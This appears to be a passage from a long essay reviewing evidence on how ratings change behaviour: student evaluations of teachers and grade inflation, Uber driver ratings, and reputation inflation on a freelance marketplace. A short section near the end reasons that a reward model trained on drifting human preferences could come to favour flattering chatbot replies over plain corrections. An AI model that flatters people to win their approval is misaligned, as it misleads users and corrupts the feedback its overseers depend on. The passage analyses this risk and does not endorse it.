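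These rankings are uncertain because a single teacher has only a small effect. Carrell and West also report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' effects on calculus and on later courses, which would mean that the professors who best prepared students for the calculus exam mostly prepared them poorly for those later courses. But the covariance they estimated directly from students' results implies a correlation of only about −0.15 and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the trade-off between the two kinds of teaching could be far weaker than the rankings suggest.

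Lenient marking can't explain the pattern, because the professors had no discretion in marking. But they saw the exam in advance and could drill students on it. Associate and full professors did 0.69 standard deviations worse than lecturers on calculus results and 0.70 better on later results. Carrell and West speculate that the less experienced teachers kept closely to the examined material while the senior ones taught more broadly. The critics of test-based pay whom Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss were worried about this danger, but here the students' ratings rewarded the drilling as well.

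A second study reached a similar result at an ordinary university, where students are more typical than air force cadets. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2010), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, followed students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. Bocconi randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course. Classes in the same course and degree programme had the same syllabus and exam questions. The researchers measured teaching effectiveness in 230 classes by the students' grades in their other compulsory courses from that term onward, after adjusting for factors such as class size, classmates' ability and lecture times. On average, students who had the best teacher of a course later got grades about 3 percent higher than students who had the worst.

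Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective got overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. When Braga and colleagues instead measured the same teachers by their students' grades in the course being rated, a teacher one standard deviation better got a rating about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Some of this link may come from lenient grading, because Bocconi teachers marked their own classes, though a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. It can't come from gratitude for the exam mark, because students filled in the rating forms before the exam.

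One alternative explanation is that students who have a bad teacher work harder the next term to catch up, which would make the teacher look effective even though the students' low rating was right. Braga and colleagues got very similar estimates when they accounted for students' earlier grades, but those grades are only a rough guide to effort, so this check doesn't rule the explanation out. Some students may also have attended a different class from the one Bocconi assigned them. Leaving out the five courses with the most unevenly crowded classes changed the results only mildly, although the smaller sample made them less certain.

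At the US Naval Academy, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, could separate good teaching from lenient grading more directly. They had the grades of every student from 1997 to 2017. In calculus, chemistry and physics, a coordinator writes the final exam and a committee marks it. The exam typically counts for 30 percent of the course grade, and the instructor has some control over the rest. The researchers estimated each instructor's effect on exam results ($E$) and on course grades ($G$), and used both to predict students' grades in the next course:

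$$\text{next grade} = \alpha E + \beta G + \text{other factors}$$

Because the equation includes both effects, $\beta$ shows what happens when an instructor gives higher course grades than the exam results would predict. Insler and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was positive and $\beta$ negative. Having an instructor one standard deviation more generous lowered a student's next grade by about 0.08 points in science and mathematics and 0.14 points in history and political science. Compared with students who had two middling calculus teachers in a row, those who had two lenient ones got grades a quarter of a point lower in the third calculus course, and those who had two strict ones got grades 0.32 points higher. Insler and colleagues think that easy grades mislead students about how hard a subject is and how much they need to study.

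Unlike Carrell and West's study, the Naval Academy study found that instructors whose students did well on the common exam also improved those students' later grades. Drilling for the exam was therefore probably not the main problem at the Naval Academy. Both studies still found that students of highly rated teachers did worse later.

Insler and colleagues took their ratings from RateMyProfessors, which had profiles for 321 of the 686 instructors, with an average of 13 ratings each. People who post there may have unusually strong feelings, but earlier research cited in the study found correlations above 0.6 between the site's ratings and universities' own evaluations. The site also asks how difficult the instructor is, which official forms rarely do. Difficult instructors got much lower overall ratings. When the researchers compared instructors of equal difficulty, the link between ratings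 and later grades reversed, and students of higher-rated instructors did better in the next course. The Naval Academy's students could apparently recognise good teaching, but they also disliked hard work. Difficulty had about four times as much effect on later grades as the overall rating did, so higher raw ratings went with lower later grades.

Students of instructors in the bottom quarter for overall rating did worse later than students of instructors in the middle half. Students of top-quarter instructors also did worse than the middle half, but by a smaller margin. A dean who used ratings only to look for failing teachers would find some, but she would also find strict ones, and the instructors whose students did best later were those with high difficulty and low overall ratings. Fewer than 2 percent of instructors were in the top quarter for both difficulty and overall rating, which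 is too few to show how their students did.

### Why a demanding teacher can get lower ratings

Braga and colleagues explain their result with a model in which nobody flatters anyone or marks gently. Teachers divide their time between real teaching, which pays off only if students work, and going over likely exam questions, which takes students less effort. If $\mu$ is the share of real teaching and $e$ is the student's effort, the student's grade is

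$$x = \mu\,h(e) + (1-\mu)\,\bar{x},$$

where $h(e)$ is what effort earns under real teaching and $\bar{x}$ is the grade that drilling gives everybody. The student's satisfaction is the grade minus the burden of the work, $x - e^2/(2\eta)$, and $\eta$ is higher for abler students, who find work less of a burden. Students choose how hard to work and then rate the teacher by their satisfaction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $h(e)$ is $e$ and that drilling gives everyone a grade of 0.5. Under a teacher who only drills, students do no work and have a satisfaction of 0.5. Under a teacher who does only real teaching, a weaker student with $\eta = 0.5$ chooses an effort of 0.5 and gets a grade of 0.5. The effort lowers his satisfaction by 0.25, to 0.25, so he prefers the teacher who drills, even though he gets the same grade and learns less. An able student with $\eta = 2$ gets a grade of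 2 under real teaching. Her satisfaction is 1, which is her grade minus 1 for the effort, so she prefers real teaching. Real teaching gets the higher average rating only if more than a third of the class are able students.

The Bocconi data fit this account. In classes with more students who scored high on the admission test, ratings agreed better with the teacher's measured effectiveness. In the model, each teacher's mix of drilling and real teaching is fixed, so ratings do harm by influencing whom the university hires and promotes. A university could therefore end up with more teachers who drill even if no teacher changed how they taught.

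Braga and colleagues also found that students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questionnaire asked about the whole course and students completed it before that day's lecture. So students' mood affects a rating meant to measure teaching. In Baker's terms, the weather's effect is risk because it averages out over many classes, unlike the distortion caused by a dislike of hard work that most students share.

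Students may also misjudge how much they are learning. *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction* (Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto, 2007) measured learning by grades in subsequent courses, though without random assignment. Evaluations rose with students' current grades but were unrelated to learning after controlling for those grades. The paper found evidence that this was partly because students didn't know how much they had learned. Aki (2014), a lecturer, writes on a statistics blog that students think demanding study methods, such as testing themselves, are inefficient, although the harder tasks teach them most. He got great evaluations for conventional lectures and lower ones after he switched to interactive classes that required more work. This is one man's recollection, and he spent five years away from lecturing between the two, but the Bocconi model would predict the lower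 evaluations.

### What grades and ratings can show without a test of learning

Most universities have no common exam or random assignment, so many researchers have compared grades with ratings instead. *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* (Stroebe, 2016) cites a summary of earlier reviews in which course grades account for about 10 percent of the variation in ratings. That link could come from lenient marking, from good teaching that raises both grades and ratings, or from a mixture of the two.

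Stroebe cites a review that found an average correlation between grades and ratings of 0.21 within classes, compared with 0.31 between classes. Differences in teaching quality between professors can't explain the correlation within classes, because students in the same class had the same teacher. Stroebe suggests several psychological causes. For example, a student who fails may blame the teacher to avoid doubting his own ability, and an angry one may use the anonymous form for revenge. But a student who was already interested in the subject may also have learned more from the same lectures, and so have had good reason to rate them highly.

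Stronger evidence comes from cases in which grades change for an outside reason. A 2017 study by Devon Gorry, described in the economics blog post *Teaching evaluations and grade inflation* (2019), examined a business school's 2014 policy recommending that average grades not normally exceed 2.8 in required introductory courses or 3.2 in intermediate ones. In classes that had been above these ceilings, average grades fell by 0.13 points and teachers' ratings fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A small cut in grades seems unlikely to have made the teaching that much worse, so students apparently do reward higher grades, as Kotchen and Love's model assumes. But the fall in ratings is surprisingly large for such a small change in grades, so students may also have resented the ceiling itself.

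### The dispute over validity

Education researchers have mostly defended student evaluations, while many economists, statisticians and psychologists have attacked them. The defence rests mainly on multisection studies, in which different instructors teach sections of the same course and all the students take a common exam. Researchers then check whether the sections with higher average ratings also have higher average exam scores. Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies in 1981 and found an average correlation of 0.43. He concluded that "students do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers". Herbert Marsh, another prominent defender, wrote in 2007 that these studies were perhaps the strongest support for the validity of evaluations, because they showed that students learned more from the teachers with better ratings. Defenders also point out that a teacher's ratings are stable over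 time and agree fairly well with other judgements, such as those of colleagues. The stability is weaker evidence, because a teacher who earns high ratings by marking leniently can do so every year.

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that the high correlations came from small studies. Some of the studies Cohen used had only five sections. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, whereas with 30 sections 0.36 is enough. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to have found very high correlations by luck. Cohen weighted small and large studies equally. When Uttl and colleagues plotted the results, they found smaller correlations in larger studies.

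They then re-analysed Cohen's data and two later collections, by Kenneth Feldman (1989), who looked at separate aspects of teaching, and Dennis Clayson (2009). Their correction uses the trend across studies of different sizes to estimate what a very large study would find.

| Collection and type of rating | Reported correlation with learning | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, overall rating of the instructor | 0.43 | 0.27 |
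| Feldman, preparation and organisation | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Feldman, clarity | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Clayson, overall rating of the instructor | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Uttl and colleagues also compiled a larger collection, covering about 2,000 sections. The average correlation was 0.23 before the correction, and they found no significant correlation after it. They suggest that institutions focused on student learning may want to stop using evaluations to measure teaching.

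The criticism of the small studies is persuasive, but the claim that ratings and learning "are not related" goes further than the numbers support. The corrected figure for Cohen's data is 0.27, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.42, so it is clearly above zero. The large studies also disagree with each other. The five largest in the new collection found correlations of 0.04, −0.26, −0.09, 0.21 and 0.29. The first three are from the three largest studies, all of which come from a single 2007 publication by Weinberg and Hashimoto. A small positive link that varies from place to place would fit these results about as well as no link at all. Clayson reached a similar conclusion. Blanchard and Zhu (2019) report that he thought the association depended on the teacher, the discipline and the level of the course, and weakened as researchers measured learning more objectively.

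*Do course evaluations truly reflect student learning?* (Beleche, Fairris and Marks, 2012), the source of the 0.21 figure, is one of the better pieces of evidence for the defence. It examined a course that ended with a common, centrally graded test that mattered to the students. Using scores from that test and one taken before the course, the researchers matched each student's learning to that student's own evaluation. Students who learned more gave slightly higher ratings. Among the 1,106 students, a gain of one standard deviation in learning went with an extra 0.05 to 0.065 points on a five-point scale, according to *Teaching evaluations and grade inflation*. That difference would be hard for a dean to notice, and Gorry's modest cut in grades moved ratings by more than twice as much.

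A weak correlation is of little use for comparing individual teachers. If ratings and learning both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen teachers is also the one whose students learned more about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With Cohen's original correlation of 0.43, it would be about 64 percent. A university that fires or promotes people because of small differences in their ratings will therefore often pick the wrong person, even if the defenders are right that ratings contain some information about learning.

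The two sides also measure different things. Multisection studies and Beleche and colleagues tested students at the end of the course they had rated, while the studies at Bocconi and the two academies followed them into later courses. Ratings can have a small positive link with final exam results and a negative link with later results, and Carrell and West found both for the same professors. The later results seem the better measure of help, because a student takes introductory calculus largely to use it afterwards. Someone who thinks a course should teach what is on its syllabus can still read the exam results as moderate support for ratings. Evidence from later courses is also rarer, and the clearest cases come from required courses at just three institutions. Ratings might work better in an elective seminar, where students have chosen to do the work.

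### Driving quality at Uber

Passengers are better placed than students to judge what they are rating, since they feel a hard stop when it happens. In *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2024) checked Uber's rating system against sensor data on how people drove. According to Stanford (2025), they examined around 6.9 million rides near downtown Chicago in early 2017 on UberX, Uber's main service. After Uber warned drivers about their low ratings, their driving improved according to the sensors as well as the passengers. In this case, pressure to raise a rating seems to have improved the service.

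Drivers who receive a warning after a bad spell might have improved anyway. Athey and colleagues also had data from a randomised experiment, which avoids this problem. Drivers who were told how they had been driving improved, especially the worst performers. But the experiment tested information about driving, not the threat attached to a rating, so it is stronger evidence for feedback in general than for star ratings.

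The researchers also found that drivers respond to what riders prefer, so the effect on driving depends on whether riders prefer gentle braking or speed. The overall standard of driving didn't seem to suffer. UberX drivers drove about as well as Chicago taxi drivers on UberTaxi, which offered taxi rides through the same app, though only the taxi drivers have to take a two-week course and pass a licensing exam. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (2019), an earlier draft of the paper, found that the UberX drivers were better. These results can't be attributed to ratings alone, because Uber also used incentives and nudges, and drivers on the two services may have differed in other ways.

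## What teachers and freelancers do when ratings begin to count

Average ratings often rise once something depends on them. The people being rated may be working harder or doing more to please, or the raters may have lowered their standards and given the same work higher scores. Universities provide the clearest evidence that the people being rated change what they do, while the clearest evidence of lower standards comes from a freelance marketplace.

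### A tenure rule in Taiwan

Until autumn 2005, a public university in Taiwan gave new assistant professors no deadline for winning tenure and renewed their appointments automatically every two years. Those hired later came under a tenure policy that counted student evaluations toward the decision. In *Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency, teaching effectiveness and student effort*, Keng (2018) treated the change as a natural experiment and compared the two groups.

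The policy made students 15 percent less likely to fail a class, which at this university meant getting less than 60 and having to repeat the course. It also seems to have left them worse prepared. Keng measured each professor's effectiveness by students' grades in subsequent courses, and the policy lowered it by 0.32 standard deviations, or about 6.6 percent of the average grade. (These are standard deviations of average grades, which vary less than individual students' grades, so the effect isn't six times as large as the 5 percent of a standard deviation that Carrell and West found at the Air Force Academy.)

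Students whose professors were under the policy studied 3 percent less, which is probably too small a change to explain the whole drop in later grades. They also missed 10 percent fewer classes, which would be odd if the professors had simply stopped demanding anything. Perhaps the classes became more enjoyable, though that is a guess.

Of the studies in this section, Keng's comes closest to showing that people adapt to ratings and become less helpful. But professors with a tenure deadline usually have to publish as well as earn good ratings, and in Kotchen and Love's model, pressure to do research also raises grades and takes time away from preparing classes. Some of the harm to students could therefore have come from professors who were busy with research, not trying to please students. The two groups of professors also joined the university at different times, so they may have differed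 in age and experience. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers would need to find a university that introduced a tenure deadline but ignored student evaluations.

### Grades before and after tenure

Most American comparisons show the same pattern. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, cites a 1998 study by Moore and Trahan at a medium-sized state university, where untenured staff gave grades half a point higher on average than tenured staff. The gap is large, but untenured staff may teach different courses, and some may have trained when grades were already higher.

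Amanda Griffith and Veronica Sovero compared instructors by gender as well as by contract. According to Wake Forest University's *New study looks at gender, teaching contracts and grade inflation*, students got significantly higher grades from women on temporary or tenure-track contracts than from women with tenure. Women who gave higher grades were also more likely to keep their jobs. If universities keep lenient graders, women who reach tenure should be more lenient than average. They grade more strictly, so some may have become stricter once their jobs were safe. Still, good teaching could raise both students' grades and an instructor's chance of staying.

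Another study, by Gourley and Madonia, found that professors get worse student evaluations after receiving tenure. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since a professor with less pressure to publish has more time for teaching. The College Fix's *Professors get worse student evaluations after receiving tenure, study finds* reports several explanations. Gourley and Madonia thought that some professors keep to the routine they developed before tenure while others put less effort into teaching. A critic at the National Association of Scholars suggested that tenured professors don't bother "sucking up to students". Gourley also mentioned that people may wait for tenure before having a first child. A fall in effort would mean that the ratings had been encouraging real help, whereas a fall in flattery would be no loss to students. Distinguishing between the two would take students'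 results in later courses, not just their evaluations.

Keng cites two papers that found no significant link between grade inflation and the use of ratings in tenure decisions. Herbert Marsh, a prominent defender of student evaluations, co-wrote both. Keng also lists eleven studies on the other side, but they concern professors' incentive to grade leniently, which is easier to show than a change in their grading.

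### Students' ratings where teachers had little at stake

At a French *grande école* (a selective institution outside the ordinary university system), student evaluations had no effect on teachers' pay or promotion. Most teachers in France are civil servants on a national salary scale. The school could replace a teacher after several bad years in a row, and drop a teaching assistant more easily, but most teachers had little reason to try to raise their ratings. Garrouste and Le Saout (2019), in *Good teaching and good grades. Can you buy pedagogy?*, used 17,560 evaluations from the school's records to see whether students rewarded high grades with better ratings anyway. The evaluations covered seven years and 97 courses in statistics, economics, finance and related subjects.

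To allow for differences in teaching ability, they compared the same teacher giving the same course in different years. When the average exam grade rose by one point out of 20, the average rating of the teacher's pedagogy rose by about 0.07 on a four-point scale. At that rate, a teacher would have to raise grades by more than three points to gain a quarter of a point in the ratings, which is a small reward for such a large change.

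In courses where the teacher marked the exam and assistants marked the homework, higher exam grades went with better ratings of the teacher, but higher homework grades did not. Students seem to have credited the person who gave the grade, rather than simply being happier with everything when their grades were good.

The evaluation forms also recorded the date. Ratings dropped just after the exam and rose again once students learned their grades, although the teaching was over by then. This is suggestive, but Garrouste and Le Saout had to infer each course's grade release date from the day most evaluations arrived. Evaluation was also optional in the early years, and students who filled in the form before the exam may have differed from those who did so afterwards. In one analysis, the drop began slightly before the exam, which hints at such a difference.

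Students may have been thanking the teacher for a good grade, or they may have taken the grade as a sign that the teaching had worked. The second explanation alone doesn't seem to account for the results of two older experiments that Stroebe describes. Greenwald and Gillmore asked students how readable the instructor's writing was, how easily they could hear the instructor and how good the classroom was. Within the same class, students who expected higher grades rated all three higher, although everyone had seen the same handwriting. Youmans and Jee had an outsider hand out chocolate bars in some classes just before the evaluation. Those classes gave an average rating of 4.07, compared with 3.85 in the classes without chocolate.

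### Have student evaluations caused grade inflation?

Stroebe argues that these small rewards have changed American universities over several decades. In his account, many students want good grades for little work, so they choose lenient teachers and rate them well. Administrators use the ratings to decide on tenure and raises. Teachers respond by grading more leniently and requiring less work, and average grades rise.

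Some teachers knowingly make their courses less demanding because of student ratings. In a small survey at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, published in 1980, 22 percent of the teachers who replied had cut material from their courses because of student evaluations, and 38 percent had made their courses easier. Stroebe points out that a teacher can also do this without intending to. Suppose a lecturer gets poor ratings and asks a few students why. They say he covers too much, leaves no time for discussion and assigns more reading than anyone else. He also notices that colleagues who win teaching awards show films. So he cuts some topics, shortens the reading list and shows a film or two. The students then do well in an exam that covers less, and both they and the lecturer think the course has improved.

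Defenders of student evaluations could point to Abrami and d'Apollonia, who argued in 1990 that excessively high standards can hurt learning as much as low ones, and that ratings help to identify teachers who strike the right balance. Stroebe objects that this lets students' willingness to work determine the content of a degree. The disagreement is partly about facts, because cutting material helps students if they were learning little from it. Evidence on study time fits Stroebe's view better. Using data from nearly 8,000 classes, Babcock estimated that students studied almost an hour less per week when they expected a grade one point higher.

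The national figures are harder to interpret. Only 29 percent of US colleges collected student evaluations in 1973, compared with 68 percent in 1983, 86 percent in 1993 and 94 percent in 2010. Average grades rose steeply in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and have risen by 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade since the 1980s. A grades made up 15 percent of letter grades in 1960, 31 percent in 1988 and 43 percent in 2006, so more than half of the increase had happened by 1988. The steepest rise came before most colleges collected evaluations, and people often attribute it to professors not wanting to expose weak students to the Vietnam draft. Evaluations also spread rapidly in the 1970s, while grades were flat. Stroebe dates the influence of evaluations from the 1980s, when they became a major source of information for administrators, which fits the later rise but doesn't establish its cause.

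Stuart Rojstaczer, who collected the grade data, attributes the later rise to evaluations becoming mandatory, students becoming more career-minded and tuition growing faster than family incomes. Students who pay a lot may expect grades that help them find jobs, and universities that depend on tuition may want to oblige. Grades have risen more steeply at private universities than at public ones, which fits this explanation better than one based on evaluations alone. Britain, where tuition is also high, has grade inflation too.

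Students can also put pressure on teachers through enrolment. Cornell University began publishing the median grade of every course in 1998 to encourage students to take harder ones. Instead, enrolment in courses with a median of A rose by 42 percent, mostly among students of average or lower ability. A department that needs to fill its courses would feel this pressure even without student evaluations.

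The higher grades could reflect better students, but Stroebe finds little evidence of that. Average scores on the SAT, a college admission test, fell by 5 percent between 1969 and 1993, though averages also depend on who takes the test. He reports that students spent 40 hours a week on academic work in 1960, 27 in 2003 and 15 in 2008. The 2008 figure probably leaves out time in class, because he also says that students spend 16 percent of their time, or about 27 hours a week, on classes, labs and study combined. Even a fall from 40 hours to 27 makes it hard to argue that students earned better grades by working harder.

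Stroebe still has to explain why grades have risen much less in physics, chemistry and mathematics, where students also evaluate their teachers and generally give them lower ratings. He suggests that scientists agree more closely on what an introductory course must contain, which leaves a teacher less room to cut material. If so, evaluations lower standards mainly where teachers are free to set their own. That seems plausible, but the tuition explanation would work equally well with the same assumption. It is reasonable to think that evaluations have contributed to grade inflation, though nobody has shown how much of the rise they explain.

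### Rising scores in a marketplace for freelance work

Teachers give university grades, but clients score freelancers, so a general rise in freelancers' scores may reflect a change in the raters. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, examined five online marketplaces and found that buyers' ratings of sellers had become substantially more positive in all of them. Two were labour marketplaces, and the others offered home-sharing, short-term rental of a durable asset, and local services.

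Filippas and colleagues had their most detailed records for one large site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. Employers there score a freelancer from one to five on skills, quality of work, availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation, and the platform combines these scores into one number. In a 2019 version of their paper, they reported that the average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Over the same period, the share of perfect scores rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the share of jobs rated below three stars fell from nearly 30 percent to almost none.

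Freelancers' scores may have risen because they got better at their work, the site improved its search tools, or bad freelancers left. But scores also rose for freelancers on their very first job, as did the scores given by first-time employers and by pairs who had worked together before. Gaining experience or finding partners they like therefore can't explain the rise alone. Better newcomers or lower prices still could, and no set of checks could rule out every other explanation.

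### Separating better work from lower standards

Filippas and colleagues instead looked to the written comments that most employers also leave, as a second sign of satisfaction less likely to drift than the stars. Employers can be franker in comments because freelancers find it harder to complain about tone than about a missing star, and because the platform doesn't average comments or show them prominently.

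The researchers trained a program to predict star ratings from the words of 1,492 comments in the earliest quarter of their data, then ran it on comments from later years. Its predictions show roughly how many stars each comment would have come with under the early standards. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the predicted average reached only 4.25. The comments therefore don't explain 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68 percent.

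Filippas and colleagues repeated the estimate with a program trained on a larger set of comments from a later period and got a share of 57 percent. They also compared the stars that came with 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from 2008 and one from 2015. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars on average in 2015, about half of the overall rise between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to the 2020 version of the paper. The earliest version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards, and the published article says only that "much" of it comes from them.

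Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates as minimums because written praise inflates too. One employer wrote that a freelancer had produced "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development!" If comments have also become more generous, they overstate how satisfied later employers were, and lower standards explain more of the rise in ratings than the estimates suggest.

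However, the method can also overstate how far standards fell. A short comment reveals only part of what an employer thought, so a program that guesses from comments will keep its guesses close to the average it learned at the start. If employers had become much happier, its guesses would have risen by less than their happiness did, and the method would count the difference as a fall in standards. The comparison of identical sentences has a similar weakness, because happier employers would give more stars with the same "thank you". The extra star for "terrible" work is harder to explain this way. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, although the later private scores support the conclusion that standards fell.

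### When private scores became public

In April 2013 the platform also began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project, and promised to keep the answers private. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who would definitely not hire the person again, 28 percent still gave four stars or more in public. Almost no employers praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public.

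From June 2014 the platform asked for a private score from 0 to 10 instead. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score edged up. The same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, so it is hard to believe that the work was improving. Filippas and colleagues also checked whether employers had moved their criticism from the public form to the private one, and concluded that they hadn't.

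In March 2015 the platform announced that it would start showing freelancers' average private scores on their profiles. To protect employers, it updated the average only after five new scores, so a freelancer normally couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately. The comments hardly changed in tone, which suggests that employers were no more satisfied. Relative to what the comments predicted, scores averaged about 0.13 points higher after the change. In the researchers' preferred estimate, they jumped by 0.07 and then rose by 0.011 each month.

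The average effect of 0.13 points is small, about 8 percent of a standard deviation in the gap between actual and predicted scores. Filippas and colleagues calculate that at the monthly rate of increase, the average score would reach a perfect ten in about seven years. They note that growth would probably slow near the top of the scale. A linear projection from little more than a year of data is also weak evidence about the next seven years.

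The batches of five also help to show why employers are generous. An employer who only feared an angry freelancer could be honest, because the freelancer wouldn't know whom to blame, but one who didn't want to damage someone's prospects would still rate generously. Since scores rose despite the batches, the researchers favour guilt over fear as the explanation. Evidence from Airbnb, a home-rental site, supports the same conclusion. When the site began hiding each side's review until the other had written one, the share of five-star ratings fell by little more than one percentage point.

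Once private scores appeared on their profiles, freelancers had a new reason to ask clients for a ten. In a survey by the platform, 20 percent of employers said they had felt pressure to leave better public feedback, so some of the rise in private scores could have come from freelancers' requests. Filippas and colleagues show that scores went up without a matching rise in satisfaction, which is good evidence that raters changed their behavior. But the study did not measure freelancers' effort or what they said to clients, so it provides very little evidence about whether freelancers changed theirs.

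### How kindness pushes scores upward

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a model that begins with a bad job. In the model, some freelancers are better than others, and an employer can give only a good or a bad rating. The next employer sees the freelancer's latest rating and pays whatever the work is worth on average from someone with that rating. A bad rating therefore costs the freelancer money. An employer who has received bad work gets some satisfaction from telling the truth, $b$, but also feels a share $c$ of the freelancer's loss $\Delta w$. The share covers guilt as well as any trouble the freelancer might cause. The employer gives a false good rating if

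$$b \le c\,\Delta w.$$

The freelancer's loss depends on how many other employers are honest. If $p$ is the share who report bad work truthfully, it is

$$\Delta w = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k-pk^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of better freelancers, $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the chances that a better or worse freelancer does a good job, and $k$ is the overall chance of a bad job. Suppose half of the freelancers are better, and that they succeed 80 percent of the time while the rest succeed 20 percent of the time. Half of all jobs then go badly. If a good job is worth 1, the model gives these results:

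| Employers who report bad work honestly | Jobs with a good rating | Pay after a good rating | Pay after a bad rating | Loss from a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Half | 75% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

When kind employers start to lie, the share of good ratings rises without any improvement in the work. A good rating also becomes worth less to the freelancer, because it no longer shows that the last job went well. If $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 among employers (both invented), the share of honest employers settles at about 43 percent. In that case, 78 percent of jobs get a good rating although only half deserve one.

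In the table, the loss from a bad rating shrinks as lying spreads, so each employer has less reason to lie. The model can therefore explain why scores settle at an inflated level, but not why pressure on raters would keep growing.

Filippas and colleagues make an informal argument about scales with more than two scores. When only a third of freelancers have perfect scores, four stars is a respectable result. Once 85 percent of jobs earn five stars, a four puts the freelancer near the bottom, and future employers will read it as a warning. An employer who would once have given decent work a four now has to give it a five to avoid harming the freelancer. This raises the average again and makes a four look even worse. The argument convincingly describes sites like Uber, where four stars is a failing average, but the formal model doesn't prove it.

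If a bad rating hurts freelancers less as lying spreads, they have less reason either to please their clients or to help them. But if any rating below five stars comes to hurt them seriously, they have more reason to avoid annoying a client, which could include keeping quiet about a flaw in the client's plan. The marketplace data aren't enough to determine which effect is stronger.

Inflation makes scores less useful to clients. In 2007, differences between freelancers accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores within a calendar quarter. By 2016 they accounted for less than a third, and the rest was noise. This calculation assumes that freelancers differed in ability as much in 2016 as in 2007.

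### Can standards drift when people rate a chatbot?

If raters lower their standards to avoid hurting someone, they should have little reason to do so when rating a product. Filippas and colleagues expect no inflation in ratings of products such as films, and note that these ratings have lower averages, vary more and sometimes fall over time. Ratings of businesses seem to lie in between. One study found that unhappy guests left fewer bad reviews after hotels began replying to them, perhaps because replies remind guests that a person is reading. Another found that replies encouraged negative reviews, because they made guests think their complaints had an effect.

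By this reasoning, ratings of chatbots should inflate less than ratings of freelancers, because a thumbs-down doesn't threaten anyone's income. Some users may still hesitate to give a low rating because they feel rude criticising a chatbot that writes like a friendly person. This is an inference from the theory and from products, not a finding about chatbots.

Raters' standards can also change for reasons other than guilt. Users who get used to good answers may become harder to please, so the share of thumbs-ups could fall even as the answers improve. A company comparing this year's share with last year's would have the same trouble as the freelance platform in telling whether the product or the raters had changed. An A/B test largely avoids this problem because both groups rate during the same period, so any general shift in standards affects both versions.

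Asking annotators to choose between two answers avoids upward drift in ratings because they can't prefer both, whereas an employer can give every freelancer five stars. The Bradley–Terry formula reflects this, since adding one point to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Drift can return if the form allows ties, because a lenient rater can call two answers equally good where a stricter one would pick a winner.

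Forced choices cancel out only changes that affect both answers equally. If people become used to warm, flattering replies, a plain correction may start to seem cold and lose comparisons it would once have won. The average win rate would stay at 50 percent, so nobody could detect the change from that average. But a reward model trained on the newer choices would score flattery more highly than one trained on the older choices.

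## What rated workers say they do to please

Filippas and colleagues could see freelancers' scores rising, but not what the freelancers did or said to raise them. Other researchers have interviewed workers, read their messages and driven for ride-hailing companies themselves. Their studies show which tactics workers use and why, but not how common each tactic is, because the workers they interviewed weren't a random sample.

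For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Rosenblat and Stark followed five online forums for Uber drivers over nine months, collected about 1,350 posts and other items, and interviewed seven drivers at length. For *Standing Out from the Crowd* (2016), Raval and Dourish used drivers' social media groups to recruit 18 drivers from across the US for interviews and to collect 121 survey responses. Nearly half of the survey respondents gave the rating system the lowest mark out of five. Drivers who join online groups may have stronger opinions or more problems than most drivers, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge of the forums they studied.

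Cameron and Rahman, in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, used a wider range of evidence. Cameron drove for a ride-hailing company between 2016 and 2019 and interviewed 63 drivers, about half of whom she met by hailing rides. Rahman interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 clients on a site that the paper calls FindWork. He also had the private messages from 200 projects that the site picked at random. These messages are especially useful because they include things freelancers wrote to clients but might not admit to an interviewer. FindWork may be the same site that Filippas and colleagues studied, since clients on both score freelancers on the same six qualities.

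### Extras that help the customer

Some of what drivers do for their ratings is good service. Many carry phone chargers for passengers. Cameron's *"Making Out" While Driving* describes a driver who gave water and sausage to two hungry football fans stuck in traffic, and another who talked with a passenger who had lost his job and seemed close to suicide. The paper's 136 interviews appear to be with the same 63 drivers, so it shouldn't count as a second sample.

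All the drivers Cameron interviewed knew their rating to the hundredth of a star. One spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun, although the higher rating brought no concrete benefit. Drivers like him seem to treat the rating as the score in a game they enjoy. They didn't report earning more in tips than other drivers, so tips don't explain their friendliness. But some of them would surely have comforted a desperate passenger without a rating system, so ratings don't fully explain it either.

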